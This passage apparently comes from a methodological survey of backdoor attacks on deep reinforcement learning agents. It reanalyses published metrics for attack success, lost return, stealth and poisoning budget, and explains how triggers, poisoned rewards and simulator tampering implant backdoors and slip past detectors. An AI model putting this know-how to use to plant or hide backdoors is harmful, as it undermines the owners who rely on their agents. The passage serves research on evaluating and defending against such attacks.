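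Separating these effects takes four returns: a normal and a backdoored agent, each with and without the trigger. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, give all four for one of their experiments. Their supply-chain attack, SCAB, targets developers who train an agent against a ready-made opponent. The malicious opponent occasionally stands still for four steps. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen sequence of actions, the opponent starts losing on purpose, which rewards the agent without any tampering with its data. These are the average returns in Pong for a PPO agent, with the opponent attempting the trigger at a rate of 3% in training:

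| Agent | No trigger | Trigger on 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| Backdoored | 15.3 | 9.4 |

AER is (18.9 − 9.4)/18.9, or 50%. But 3.6 of those 9.5 lost points were already missing without the trigger. The normal agent did slightly better when its opponent kept pausing, so the trigger itself is harmless. The loss that depends on both the trigger and the backdoor is

$$(15.3-9.4)-(18.9-19.4)=6.4\ \text{points},$$

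or about a third of a normal agent's return.

The distinction matters more as the attacker poisons more of the training. When Liu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5%, the share of triggers that worked rose from 33% to 55%, and AER at the same trigger frequency rose from 37% to 44%. But the trigger lowered the backdoored agent's return by only 1.7 points at the higher rate, compared with 6.9 at the lower one. Most of the AER at the higher rate came from the agent playing worse even without the trigger, with a clean return of 12.2.

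### The reported 80% loss

Liu and colleagues report that SCAB activates over 90% of triggered actions and reduces the average return by 80%. They tested twelve combinations of game, learning algorithm and network type, and only Boxing with PPO and an LSTM (a network that can remember earlier observations) passed 90%. The conference abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* accordingly calls the 90% figure a peak.

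Three of the twelve combinations lost more than 80% of their own clean return, all of them with LSTMs and with the trigger on 30% of steps. Agents that saw only the last ten frames lost between 28% and 44% at that frequency. Liu and colleagues started triggers at random when they measured success rates, but trained a separate network to time the triggers when they measured return.

A percentage loss depends on where the game's scale puts zero, so an agent can lose 80% of its reward without being close to total defeat. In Boxing, the score is punches landed minus punches taken, from −100 to 100. The PPO agent with an LSTM fell from 82.6 to 13.1, a loss of 84%, but was still beating its opponent on average. Measured from −100, the loss is 38%. BadRL's AER of 100% on Pong is ambiguous in the same way, because Pong scores run from −21 to 21. If Cui and colleagues used raw scores, 100% means that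 the agent drew level with its opponent on average, and a complete defeat would be near 200%.

A random agent's score would make a better zero point. Ma and colleagues list it for each task beside the agent's scores with the backdoor inactive and active, so readers can see how close the trigger brings a trained agent's score to a random agent's. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, handles differing reward scales by measuring what fraction of the gap between poisoned and clean performance a defence closes.

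### Wins, losses and ties

In a two-player game, researchers can count wins instead of points. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) does this in four MuJoCo contests between simulated ants or humanoids. The trigger is an opponent that briefly stands still, after which the backdoored agent should fail as quickly as possible. The percentages come from 1,000 games per setting, first without the trigger and then with it.

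| Contest | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 45.0% → 73.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 52.2% → 20.8% | 0.7% → 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.9% → 17.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% → 10.9% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 42.2% → 54.7% |

The victim won less often in every contest, by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues count the additional ties as damage too, because wins fell and losses rose. That reasoning fails for the humanoid version of Run to Goal, where wins fell the most, because losses also fell, by 31 points. The opponent therefore won less often after using the trigger. The backdoor helped an attacker who only wanted to stop the victim from winning, but not one who wanted to win the race. If a tie counts as half a win, the victim's result hardly changed, from about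 47% to about 45%.

The rules of a contest can also keep a working backdoor from showing up in the results. In Sumo, the match is a tie if an agent falls over before the two agents have touched, so a victim that collapsed immediately would not lose. Wang and colleagues therefore delayed the trigger until about 60 steps into the match.

They timed how long a motionless agent takes to lose to a normal one, but they do not report how often a normal agent wins when its opponent shows the trigger. It might win more often than usual, in which case the table understates the harm. But they point out that in the ant version of Run to Goal, a motionless agent blocks the other's path, so the trigger could cost even a normal agent some wins.

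### Obedience without much harm

In the bitcoin-trading task in SleeperNets, the agent obeys the trigger almost every time but may lose little reward, since it can reverse a bad bet the next day. Rathbun and colleagues chose "bet everything on a fall" as the target action because their price data came from a boom, when such a bet could be very costly. Most attacks still worked, which they attribute to the agent's ability to reverse the bet. They suggest that TrojDRL and BadRL struggled in Highway Merge because merging right at the wrong moment can easily cause a crash.

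If they are right, ASR tends to be highest where the target action does least harm, since an agent more readily learns an action that loses it little reward. This would be a serious problem for anyone who uses ASR to measure danger. The trading results can't confirm or refute this, because Rathbun and colleagues do not report how much money the triggered agents lost.

Lost reward can also miss serious harm. For example, a delivery robot that knocks someone over but still arrives on time might lose no reward. *PNAct* (2025) studies agents that have to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. It measures an attack by whether the trigger makes the agent exceed that limit.

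We can learn little about a backdoor's danger from an ASR of 100% until we measure how much reward the agent loses by taking the target action. Lost return depends on the trigger schedule and the task as well as the backdoor, and without a normal agent as a control, some of the loss may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Using lost return to measure success also assumes that the attacker wants the agent to do badly. Someone who makes a trading agent buy a particular coin, in order to sell their own holdings at a better price, may cost the agent's owner almost nothing. AER would then be close to zero even though the attacker got what they wanted, and ASR would be the better measure.

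## Stealth measured by clean return, and by whether the attack passes inspection

The owner of a backdoored agent doesn't know the trigger, so the obvious check is how well the agent plays without it. Most papers call an attack stealthy if the agent's clean return is close to that of a normally trained agent. Rathbun and colleagues use this definition in the Q-Incept paper because, they say, it is the best established, but they acknowledge that the most relevant definition depends on the application.

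Kiourti and colleagues call the difference between the two clean returns, $|J(\pi,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E)|$, the performance gap. They want it to be small, but their definition doesn't fix how small. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues divide one return by the other instead:

$$\text{clean return ratio}=\frac{J(\tilde\pi,E)}{J(\pi,E)}.$$

As before, $\pi$ is the normal policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the backdoored policy and $E$ is the clean game. If a normal agent averages 400 points and a backdoored agent averages 380, the gap is 20 points and the ratio is 95%.

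The ratio allows comparisons between games with different scoring, but only where returns are positive. In the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues sensibly report raw average returns for Reacher, which are −5.4 for normal agents, −5.1 under Daze and −15.8 under TrojDRL. The ratio would be 94% for Daze and 293% for TrojDRL, even though Daze's agents did slightly better than normal and TrojDRL's did far worse.

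### Returns recorded during and after training

For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues record the agent's return during training, since that is what the victim sees. Kiourti and colleagues also plot scores during training, with one curve for clean play and another for play with the trigger. The Q-Incept and Daze papers instead define clean return for the finished agent, as the backdoored policy's expected return from the start of a clean episode, averaged over 100 episodes and five seeds.

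The difference between training score and clean return matters more for inner-loop attacks than for outer-loop attacks. In an outer-loop attack, the agent finishes a clean episode before the attacker edits the record. If the owner's software has already logged the score, the triggered steps cannot lower it, although later scores may fall if training on the altered data makes the agent play worse. In an inner-loop attack, the trigger appears during play. If the agent responds as the attacker intends, it may lose reward immediately, so the training score can fall even if the agent plays perfectly whenever the trigger is absent.

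A rough calculation for Highway Merge gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose an episode lasts 15 steps and the attacker triggers 0.5% of all steps, the budget in the SleeperNets experiments. About 7% of episodes then contain a trigger. If the agent obeys 57% of the time, which was TrojDRL's ASR there, and each obeyed trigger costs half an episode's return, the recorded return falls by about 2%. TrojDRL's clean return ratio on this task was 91.4%, so the triggered steps might explain a quarter of the shortfall. The rest would be a real loss of driving skill. (The log could also err in the other direction. If the attacker changes a reward before the software adds it up, the bonus for obeying counts as part of the score.)

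Daze is an inner-loop attack too. On Half Cheetah, the simulator replaced the agent's actions with random ones on 2% of training steps, in addition to the 1% that carried the trigger. The paper's definition of clean return excludes these steps, so a victim watching the training curve might see lower scores than those in the table.

### How much "no loss" proves

Rathbun and colleagues conclude that SleeperNets produces agents that perform at least 96.5% as well as normal ones. The table gives the mean clean return ratios over three seeds, with the standard deviations from the main results.

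| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL (weak) | BadRL (hand-made trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% ± 24.1% | 97.7% ± 12.2% | 84.4% ± 6.7% |
| Q\*bert | 100% ± 12.9% | 100% ± 10.2% | 100% ± 12.6% |
| Car Racing | 97.0% ± 6.3% | 26.6% ± 26.1% | 98.1% ± 9.9% |
| Highway Merge | 99.0% ± 0.4% | 91.4% ± 3.6% | 100% ± 0.0% |
| Safety Car | 96.5% ± 25.4% | 81.3% ± 30.9% | 83.6% ± 38.8% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% ± 18.5% | 100% ± 13.4% | 100% ± 11.5% |

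The clean return ratio can expose a clumsy attack. TrojDRL's agents on Car Racing earned about a quarter of the normal return, so no owner would deploy them.

The claim of "at least 96.5%" is less secure. If the deviation on Safety Car is the spread between the three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the average ratio is

$$96.5\%\pm4.30\times\frac{25.4\%}{\sqrt3},$$

or roughly 33% to 160%. The factor of 4.30 is so large because three runs give a very poor estimate of their own spread. On Highway Merge, the same calculation gives 98% to 100%, so in that task the evidence for a negligible loss is good.

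Rathbun and colleagues also cap the ratios at 100%. Their bitcoin result has an average of 100% and a standard deviation of 18.5 points. If they had capped each run separately, every run would have to score exactly 100% to give that average, and the deviation would be zero. They must therefore have capped the average, so the true average could be anything from 100% upwards. Few owners would complain about an agent that trades better than expected, even though the formal definition of stealth counts gains as well as losses.

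The main table again contains each attack's best result. In other settings where SleeperNets had an ASR of 100%, its clean return ratio fell as low as 90.7% on Breakout and 94.2% on Q\*bert.

The standard deviations are doubtful because the main table and the appendix disagree. For SleeperNets on Breakout, the standard deviation is 24.1 points in the main table but at most 10.6 in any of the appendix's six settings. For TrojDRL on Car Racing, it is 26.1 in the main table and 62.2 in the appendix, although the average is the same. The smaller figure gives a confidence interval that ends at about 91%, which makes the loss of return statistically clear, but the interval extends well past 100% if the larger figure is right.

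### A drop of a third on Pacman

In the Daze paper's results on the Atari game Pacman, the average clean return of agents with a TrojDRL backdoor was 32% lower than that of normal agents, but the difference is statistically inconclusive. Normal agents averaged 628.7 with a standard deviation of 236.5, and backdoored agents averaged 427.8 with a standard deviation of 56.3.

Judging it depends on what the deviations cover. Rathbun and colleagues computed them "over 100 trajectories and 5 training seeds", which could mean the spread between single games or between trained agents. The spread between agents seems more likely. On Breakout, the normal agents' deviation is only 9.4 around an average of 476.5, which is very little for single games. The Q-Incept paper describes its averaging in nearly the same words, and one of its results, an average ASR of 4.42% with a deviation of 9.88%, is exactly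 what one seed at 22.1% and four at zero would give.

With five seeds for each kind of agent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{236.5^2}{5}+\frac{56.3^2}{5}}\approx 108.7.$$

Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, multiplies this by about 2.67 for a 95% interval:

$$200.9\pm2.67\times108.7\approx 200.9\pm290.$$

The true effect of the attack could therefore be anywhere from a gain of 89 points to a loss of 491. The p-value is about 0.13, so the drop is not significant by the usual standard.

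If the deviations instead covered 500 single games for each kind of agent, the same arithmetic would give a loss of between 180 and 222 points. That narrow interval would describe only the ten agents that Rathbun and colleagues trained. The number of seeds is what matters for predicting how the attack would affect another agent, because a hundred games by one agent are good evidence about that agent but little evidence about the next.

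The interval for TrojDRL on Pacman includes zero, but it also includes a loss of more than three quarters of the normal return, so the p-value is not evidence that the attack does no harm. If a non-significant difference counts as stealth, almost any attack would pass with few enough seeds and noisy enough training.

The Daze paper uses a looser rule with the same flaw. Rathbun and colleagues varied two attack settings on Hopper and reported that all but one of the average clean returns were within one standard deviation of a normal agent's. TrojDRL would pass this test on Pacman despite losing a third of the return, because normal Pacman agents vary so much. The Hopper claim is also not quite right. Normal agents averaged 2,085 with a standard deviation of 287. The reported exception was below that range, but five more of the sixteen settings were above it.

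Some of the baselines also need checking. The Daze paper lists the same Hopper return for normal TD3 agents as for normal PPO agents, 2,085.4 ± 287.0, which is probably a copying error. If so, the paper has no valid baseline for its finding that Daze does not reduce the clean return of TD3 agents on Hopper. On Pacman, the Daze paper reports that Q-Incept has an ASR of 100% and a clean return of 457.1 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The Q-Incept paper instead reports that return for agents poisoned at 0.1%, with an ASR of 60.1%, and a return of 583.0 for agents poisoned at 0.3%. Daze's return was 591.8, so if the 583.0 figure is correct, most of its apparent advantage in clean return over Q-Incept disappears.

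### Testing for equality

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test requires evidence that the difference in clean return is negligible. The researcher first states a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They then test two hypotheses, that the loss is at least $\Delta$ and that the gain is at least $\Delta$, and claim equivalence only if they reject both at the 5% level. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

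A margin of 10% of the normal return is 63 points on Pacman. The 90% interval for TrojDRL runs from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 426, which extends far beyond that margin, so the attack fails the test. Since it also showed no significant loss, five seeds are too few to tell whether TrojDRL preserves the normal return.

On Breakout, normal agents averaged a return of 476.5 ± 9.4 over five seeds, and agents backdoored with Daze averaged 465.6 ± 31.1. If these deviations are again across seeds, the 90% interval for the change in return runs from a loss of 41 points to a gain of 19. That loss is within the margin of 48 points, a tenth of the normal return. Five seeds are therefore enough to say with some confidence that Daze reduces a Breakout agent's return by less than a tenth, a much stronger claim than "no significant drop".

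This kind of proof requires many training runs when a game's results are noisy. If an attack had no effect on Pacman, and backdoored agents varied as much as normal ones, a researcher would need roughly 240 seeds for each kind of agent to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 10%. Researchers measuring stealth would do better to choose tasks on which normal training gives consistent results.

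The margin has to come from outside the data, and the choice depends on whom the attacker has to fool. An owner usually trains one agent and has no clean agent to compare it with. A Pacman score of 428 is only 0.85 standard deviations below the normal average, so it would not look odd by itself. If the returns of normally trained agents follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, two such agents would differ by about 267 points on average. An attack could therefore reduce its victims' return by a third and still go unnoticed. For a researcher who wants to know whether the attack damages clean play, the size of that loss matters more than whether an owner would notice it.

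### Rewards outside the game's range

Clean return does not show whether the training data was poisoned. In the Q-Incept paper, the attacker could alter up to 10% of all training steps on Highway Merge. The agents attacked with Q-Incept took the target action on 62% of triggered observations and had a clean return of 14.85. SleeperNets and TrojDRL both failed on that task, and their agents had clean returns of 15.14 and 15.11. An owner who looked only at the Q-Incept agents' score would be unlikely to suspect an attack.

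Rathbun and colleagues argue that such an owner should look at the rewards. Every environment has a smallest and a largest possible reward, and earlier attacks ignored these limits. On Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 in their set-up, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. They propose flagging every reward outside the environment's range. This check raises no false alarms, since a genuine reward cannot fall outside the range, and it does not affect training.

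The owner needs to know the true range of rewards. TrojDRL, as Kiourti and colleagues first described it, uses only +1 and −1, and they assume that rewards have been scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A check against that nominal range would flag none of the altered rewards. Breaking bricks in Breakout never earns a negative reward, however, so a check against the game's actual range would flag every −1, and the attack on Breakout failed without these penalties.

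An owner can also clip rewards to the range, and many training programs routinely do so. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attacks with every altered reward kept within the limits seen so far in clean play. The table compares their results with those for unrestricted rewards in the Daze paper, all at a stated poisoning rate of 0.3% and with the same target actions.

| Game | SleeperNets, unrestricted | SleeperNets, bounded | TrojDRL, unrestricted | TrojDRL, bounded | Q-Incept, bounded |
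|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 100% | 55.6% ± 39.3% | 88.2% ± 6.3% | 22.5% ± 20.7% | 100% |
| Frogger | 100% | 0.0% | 95.7% ± 3.1% | 4.4% ± 9.9% | 100% |
| Pacman | 100% | 11.3% ± 6.9% | 98.6% ± 0.7% | 13.5% ± 4.5% | 100% |

(TrojDRL's unrestricted result on Q\*bert is identical to one in the SleeperNets paper, where the poisoning budget was 0.03%, so it may not come from a run at 0.3%.)

The bounds nearly eliminate both older attacks on Frogger and Pacman. They make no difference on Breakout, where SleeperNets still had an ASR of 100% and TrojDRL 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Rathbun and colleagues put this down to how little a single action matters in Breakout. The paddle can often stand still for several steps without consequence, so a small reward is enough to make the target action worthwhile. In Frogger, a step down at the wrong moment can end the attempt, and a reward of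 at most 1 does not make up for that.

Results with bounded rewards were mixed on the other tasks. On Safety Car, SleeperNets kept an ASR of 87% and TrojDRL kept 54%. On CAGE-2, a network-defence task, SleeperNets had an ASR of 0.1% and TrojDRL had 5.6%, compared with 93% for Q-Incept.

The older attacks did better on both Frogger and Pacman with less poisoning. When Rathbun and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on Frogger from 0.3% to 0.1%, attack success rose from 0% to 46% for SleeperNets and from 4% to 44% for TrojDRL. This may be because, when the bonus is too small to outweigh the harm, each additional triggered step gives the agent more practice in avoiding the target action.

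These results change the ranking of the attacks. SleeperNets looks perfect on ASR and good on clean return, but an owner who clips rewards would have stopped it on Frogger without knowing it was there. Q-Incept passes the range check by design. Rathbun and colleagues also call its rewards indistinguishable from natural ones, citing a plot of rewards on Q\*bert, but the plot supports only the narrower claim that no reward leaves the range. An attacker who uses the permitted extremes more often than the game does would still change the distribution of rewards, which a statistical test might detect.

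Daze passes any check on rewards because it never alters them. The attack is in the simulator's code, so inspecting that code could reveal it. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the owner can analyse, but warn that such analysis can fail.

### Inspecting the trained network

An owner who downloads a finished agent has no training data to check, so they have to examine the network itself. Security researchers developed several tests for this using image classifiers. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small pattern that pushes almost any input towards one output. If the pattern is unusually small, the network is suspect. Activation clustering groups the network's internal responses to inputs that share a label. If the responses form two distinct groups, one group may come from poisoned inputs.

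Kiourti and colleagues reported that existing detectors, all designed for classifiers, failed to identify TrojDRL's backdoors, and that untargeted attacks could be especially hard to detect. They took this as a reason to develop defences for reinforcement learning.

Later tests by other researchers make TrojDRL look less stealthy. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* tried two newer defences on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and both neutralised TrojDRL in all three games. InfrectroRL, the attack introduced in that paper, got past both. TrojDRL's clean return did not change between the earlier tests and these, but whether it passed inspection did, because that depends on which detectors exist and which ones researchers try.

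The paper describes TrojDRL as "sanitized", which is different from being detected. A defence that cleans the agent's observations can stop the trigger from working while leaving the owner unaware of the backdoor. The attack is then unsuccessful, but it has failed on stealth only if somebody was alerted.

Any detection result also needs a false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored agents and 10% of normal ones, and one in 100 downloaded agents has a backdoor. Only about 8% of the flagged agents are backdoored, and an owner may start to ignore the warnings. A detector that never flags anything has no false alarms, but every attack passes it. A report that an attack evaded detection is therefore informative only if the same detector, at the same threshold, catches other backdoors and rarely flags normal agents.

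In their plasticity study, Ma and colleagues report that backdoored agents consistently have an abnormally sharp loss landscape, meaning that the training error rises unusually steeply when the network's weights change slightly. They found this both in agents backdoored from the start of training and in finished agents with a backdoor added later. An owner could therefore detect a backdoor without finding the trigger, even if the agent's return is normal. But the owner would need to know what sharpness is normal for the task and training method, which again requires clean agents for comparison.

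### Triggers that are hard to see

Stealth can also mean that the trigger is hard to notice in the observation. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "perceptual stealth" and presents SpecDRL, an outer-loop attack that aims for it. SpecDRL places the trigger in the parts of the observation with the lowest estimated sensitivity. The abstract claims that the attack reaches an ASR close to 100% in 12 Atari games and maintains clean performance. It gives no value or metric for perceptual stealth, so SpecDRL is difficult to compare with other attacks on this point.

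Research on image classifiers commonly uses two scales to measure how visible a trigger is. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and identical images score 1. LPIPS compares a trained image network's responses to the two images, and identical images score 0. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses both. For one attack, its alternative triggers had an LPIPS of about 0.13, which the paper treats as imperceptible, but an SSIM of only 0.19 to 0.25, far below 1. The same trigger could therefore look well hidden or obvious, depending on which score a paper reported.

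It is not clear how much this matters for Atari agents. The Pacman agents in the Daze experiments trained for 40 million steps, and nobody watches that many frames. A person is more likely to see the trigger after training, when the attacker uses it, for instance by placing it on an object in front of a robot's camera. During training, an automatic scan of the observations is a more realistic threat to the attacker than a human observer, and it may detect patterns that people would miss.

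In control tasks such as Hopper, the observation is a list of sensor readings, so image scales do not apply. The natural test is whether the reading is plausible. Ma and colleagues give examples of triggers in which the attacker tampers with one sensor. In Hopper, the sensor reports a body angle of 5. If the unit is radians, the robot has turned 286 degrees, and a simple range check would flag the reading. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the sensor that detects contact between the left leg and the ground reports 0. That value should be ordinary while the craft is in the air, so a range check would not flag it. However, a backdoor that responded to this reading alone would also activate during normal flight and lower the clean return.

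## Cost measured by the share of training steps poisoned

Most papers report the cost of an attack as its poisoning rate, the share of training steps that the attacker altered. This single number means roughly the same thing in every environment. It also resembles the usual measure in research on image classifiers, the share of training images that carry the trigger.

The rate also affects the risk of discovery. Cui and colleagues argue that a victim may inspect observations from time to time, so an attacker who alters fewer of them runs less risk. If the victim looks at $n$ randomly chosen observations and recognises the trigger on sight, the chance of finding at least one is

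$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the poisoning rate. With 1,000 observations, the chance is about 22% at TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, about 3% at BadRL's rate of 0.003%, and practically 100% at a rate of 1%.

Automatic checks can also fail when few states are poisoned. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering on agents poisoned by the weak version of TrojDRL, but the algorithm never separated the poisoned states into their own cluster. They attributed this to the small number of poisoned states.

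### From percentages to counts

A small percentage of training steps can still be a large number. TrojDRL poisoned 0.025% of training states, or 20,000 out of 80 million. Its untargeted attacks needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states (0.1% to 0.4%), depending on the game.

Training length varies so much that the same number of poisoned steps can give very different poisoning rates. The table converts some of the rates in the TrojDRL and Daze papers into step counts. The Daze counts include only the steps that carried the trigger.

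| Attack and task | Poisoning rate | Training steps | Poisoned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, targeted, five Atari games | 0.025% | 80 million | 20,000 |
| Daze, Pacman | 0.3% | 40 million | 120,000 |
| Daze, Breakout | 0.3% | 15 million | 45,000 |
| Daze, Frogger | 0.3% | 10 million | 30,000 |
| Daze, Hopper | 1% | 2 million | 20,000 |

Daze on Hopper has 40 times the poisoning rate of TrojDRL but the same number of poisoned steps. The rate determines the attacker's risk if the victim inspects a random sample, but the number of poisoned steps matters more if the victim scans all the data automatically, because each one is another chance for the scan to detect the attack.

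BadRL's figures are harder to convert. BadRL reports poisoning rates of 0.003% on Pong and Breakout and 0.002% on Q\*bert and Space Invaders, between about a twelfth and an eighth of TrojDRL's. On Breakout, it reports an ASR of 100% after 30,000 training steps. If each step were one observation, 0.003% would be less than one observation. A "training step" here is therefore probably a network update, which can use many observations, so the number of poisoned observations is unclear.

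### What counts as a step

Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames, and the game repeats that action in between. If TrojDRL's 80 million states are decisions made in this way, the game ran for 320 million frames. Dividing the 20,000 poisoned states by the number of frames would give a rate of 0.006% for the same attack.

Frame stacking further complicates the count because one poisoned step can affect several observations. In the SleeperNets experiments, Rathbun and colleagues count an observation with the trigger in all four frames as one poisoned step. If the attacker instead has to show the trigger on the screen for four frames in a row, the three observations before the fully triggered one and the three after it also contain some triggered frames. That makes seven affected observations, so a nominal rate of 0.03% could mean that up to 0.21% of observations contain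 triggered frames.

Papers also disagree about which alterations to count. Cui and colleagues write the attacker's constraint as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[(s_t,a_t,r_t)\neq(\tilde s_t,\tilde a_t,\tilde r_t)\big]\le\epsilon,$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and the tildes mark the data after the attack. A step counts if the attacker changed its observation, its action or its reward. The SleeperNets paper counts only observations with a trigger. But SleeperNets also adjusts the reward of the step before each triggered one, so under Cui and colleagues' definition its rate would be up to twice as high.

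The difference is larger for Daze if we also count the random actions that follow an ignored trigger. They raise the total from 1% of training steps to 3% on Half Cheetah, or about 60,000 steps, and from 0.3% to 0.49% on Breakout. In the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues list both figures and acknowledge that the attack has an effectively higher poisoning rate than the attacks it is compared with. They argue that the comparison is fair because raising the rate did not help the other attacks and often lowered their clean return. That is a reasonable defense, but 3% is still the better estimate of the share of steps Daze poisoned on Half Cheetah.

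### Budget, rate and annealing

In Cui and colleagues' formula, the left-hand side is the poisoning rate and $\epsilon$ on the right is the poisoning budget, the highest rate the attacker allows themselves. The rate can be far below the budget. BadRL used very little of its 0.5% budget on Highway Merge in the SleeperNets comparison because it poisons only the most harmful states. On Q\*bert, its poisoning rate also started low but ended close to the 0.03% budget.

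SleeperNets also falls below its budget because of what Rathbun and colleagues call annealing. The attacker stops poisoning while the backdoor's ASR is 100% and resumes if the ASR drops. This lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout, from a budget of 0.03%, and to 0.0006% in the bitcoin-trading task, from a budget of 0.005%. If the Breakout agents trained for 15 million steps, as in the group's later work, 0.001% would be 150 triggered observations.

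Annealing requires the attacker to keep measuring ASR while the victim's agent trains. An inner-loop attacker could tally how often the agent obeys the trigger, but an outer-loop attacker adds the trigger only after the agent has chosen its recorded actions, so they have to repeatedly run the victim's current network on triggered copies of the observations. The poisoning rate does not include this work. Kiourti and colleagues fixed TrojDRL's schedule in advance and warned that checking on the agent during training could add significant overhead.

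With annealing, the poisoning rate also depends partly on the attack's success, because an attack that works early stops poisoning, while one that never reaches 100% ASR continues. Rathbun and colleagues applied the rule to all three attacks in their comparison, which was fair, and SleeperNets had the lowest rate everywhere except on Highway Merge. But a low annealed rate and a high ASR both reflect the same early success, so they are not independent advantages.

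(The published SleeperNets algorithm also rounds the number of poisoned steps in each episode down to a whole number. With a budget of 0.03%, this would leave every episode shorter than 3,334 steps untouched, so the working code presumably handles fractions differently.)

### How success changes with the amount of poisoning

A single result, such as an ASR of 100% at a budget of 0.5%, doesn't show whether half the budget would have been enough or whether twice as much would have ruined the agent. To find out, researchers have to repeat the attack at several budgets and plot the results. Rathbun and colleagues did this for SleeperNets on Highway Merge, using three seeds per budget and the same reward settings throughout.

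| Poisoning budget | ASR | Clean return ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% ± 0.4% | 99.9% ± 0.0% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% ± 1.8% | 98.8% ± 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 100% ± 0.0% | 99.1% ± 0.3% |
| 1% | 100% ± 0.0% | 96.5% ± 7.9% |
| 2.5% | 100% ± 0.0% | 98.0% ± 2.2% |
| 5% | 99.9% ± 0.2% | 77.4% ± 36.3% |

SleeperNets' success rate on this task rises steeply with the share of training steps poisoned. The attack is useless at 0.1% but nearly always works at 0.25%. A researcher who tested only 0.1% would have concluded that it fails on this task.

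At the other end, clean return falls while ASR stays almost perfect. The average ratio of 77% probably does not describe a typical agent. Two runs at about 98% and one at about 35% would give this average and standard deviation, so one agent in three may have largely failed to learn to drive.

A curve also allows a more useful comparison between attacks. Suppose an attacker wants an ASR of at least 90% and a clean return of at least 95% of normal. On average, SleeperNets met both conditions at every tested budget from 0.25% to 2.5%. TrojDRL did not meet both at any tested budget. It passed 90% ASR only at a budget of 2.5%, where its agents lost 11% of their clean return, and at 5% they lost 35%. These figures follow the paper's text because its table appears to have swapped the rows for TrojDRL and BadRL.

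Kiourti and colleagues found a similar upper limit on Breakout. When they poisoned 1 million of the 80 million states, 50 times their usual number, the agent failed to learn the game. SleeperNets agents tolerated the same rate, 1.25%, on Highway Merge. The amount of poisoning an agent can withstand therefore seems to depend on the attack and the task, though a single training curve on one game is weak evidence for where the limit lies. The timing of the poisoning also affects the outcome.

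More poisoning can lower ASR. For Daze on Hopper, Rathbun and colleagues varied both the poisoning rate and the "daze factor" $k$, which sets how long the random actions last. The simulator multiplies $k$ by the gap between the agent's action and the target, then rounds up to get the number of random steps. The largest possible gap is 2, so with $k=16$ the agent acts randomly for up to 32 steps. The table gives the ASR over five seeds.

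| Daze factor | Rate 0.25% | Rate 0.5% | Rate 1% | Rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=4$ | 79.7% ± 3.4% | 89.3% ± 3.6% | 69.9% ± 12.3% | 55.0% ± 13.1% |
| $k=8$ | 86.9% ± 7.9% | 94.1% ± 4.2% | 92.4% ± 4.3% | 85.8% ± 6.6% |
| $k=16$ | 95.2% ± 1.9% | 98.1% ± 1.3% | 95.6% ± 2.0% | 85.8% ± 17.9% |

In each row, ASR peaks at a rate of 0.5%. The fall at $k=4$, from 89% to 55%, is too large to be noise between seeds. The fall at $k=16$ is less certain because the results at a rate of 2% vary widely. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the rate only has to be high enough, and that raising it further mainly makes training unstable.

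The table also shows that an attacker can lower the poisoning rate by making each trigger more disruptive. With $k=16$ and a rate of 0.25%, Daze does at least as well as with $k=8$ and a rate of 1%. The trigger appears a quarter as often, but each time the agent disobeys it, up to twice as many random steps follow. The paper doesn't give the share of random steps for each setting, so total interference could have gone up or down.

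### Costs that the rate leaves out

The size of the altered rewards can matter as much as their number. On Highway Merge, with the poisoning budget fixed at 0.5%, Rathbun and colleagues increased the reward for obeying the trigger from 10 to 40. TrojDRL's ASR rose from 4% to 57%, and SleeperNets' rose from 84% to 100%. In the group's later tests on this task, agents earned a return of about 15 per clean episode. A single altered reward of 40 is therefore larger than the return from two clean episodes, but it adds no more to the poisoning rate than changing a reward by 0.1 would.

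The share of steps poisoned also doesn't reflect whether an attack needs control over the agent's actions. The strong version of TrojDRL forces the agent to take the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest, so the agent sees both the reward and the penalty even if it would rarely have chosen the target action itself. BadRL's main version also overrides actions. Cui and colleagues found that ASR fell without these overrides, and Rathbun and colleagues argue that they are easier to detect. At the same poisoning rate, an attack that needs to override actions is harder to carry out than one that only changes observations and rewards.

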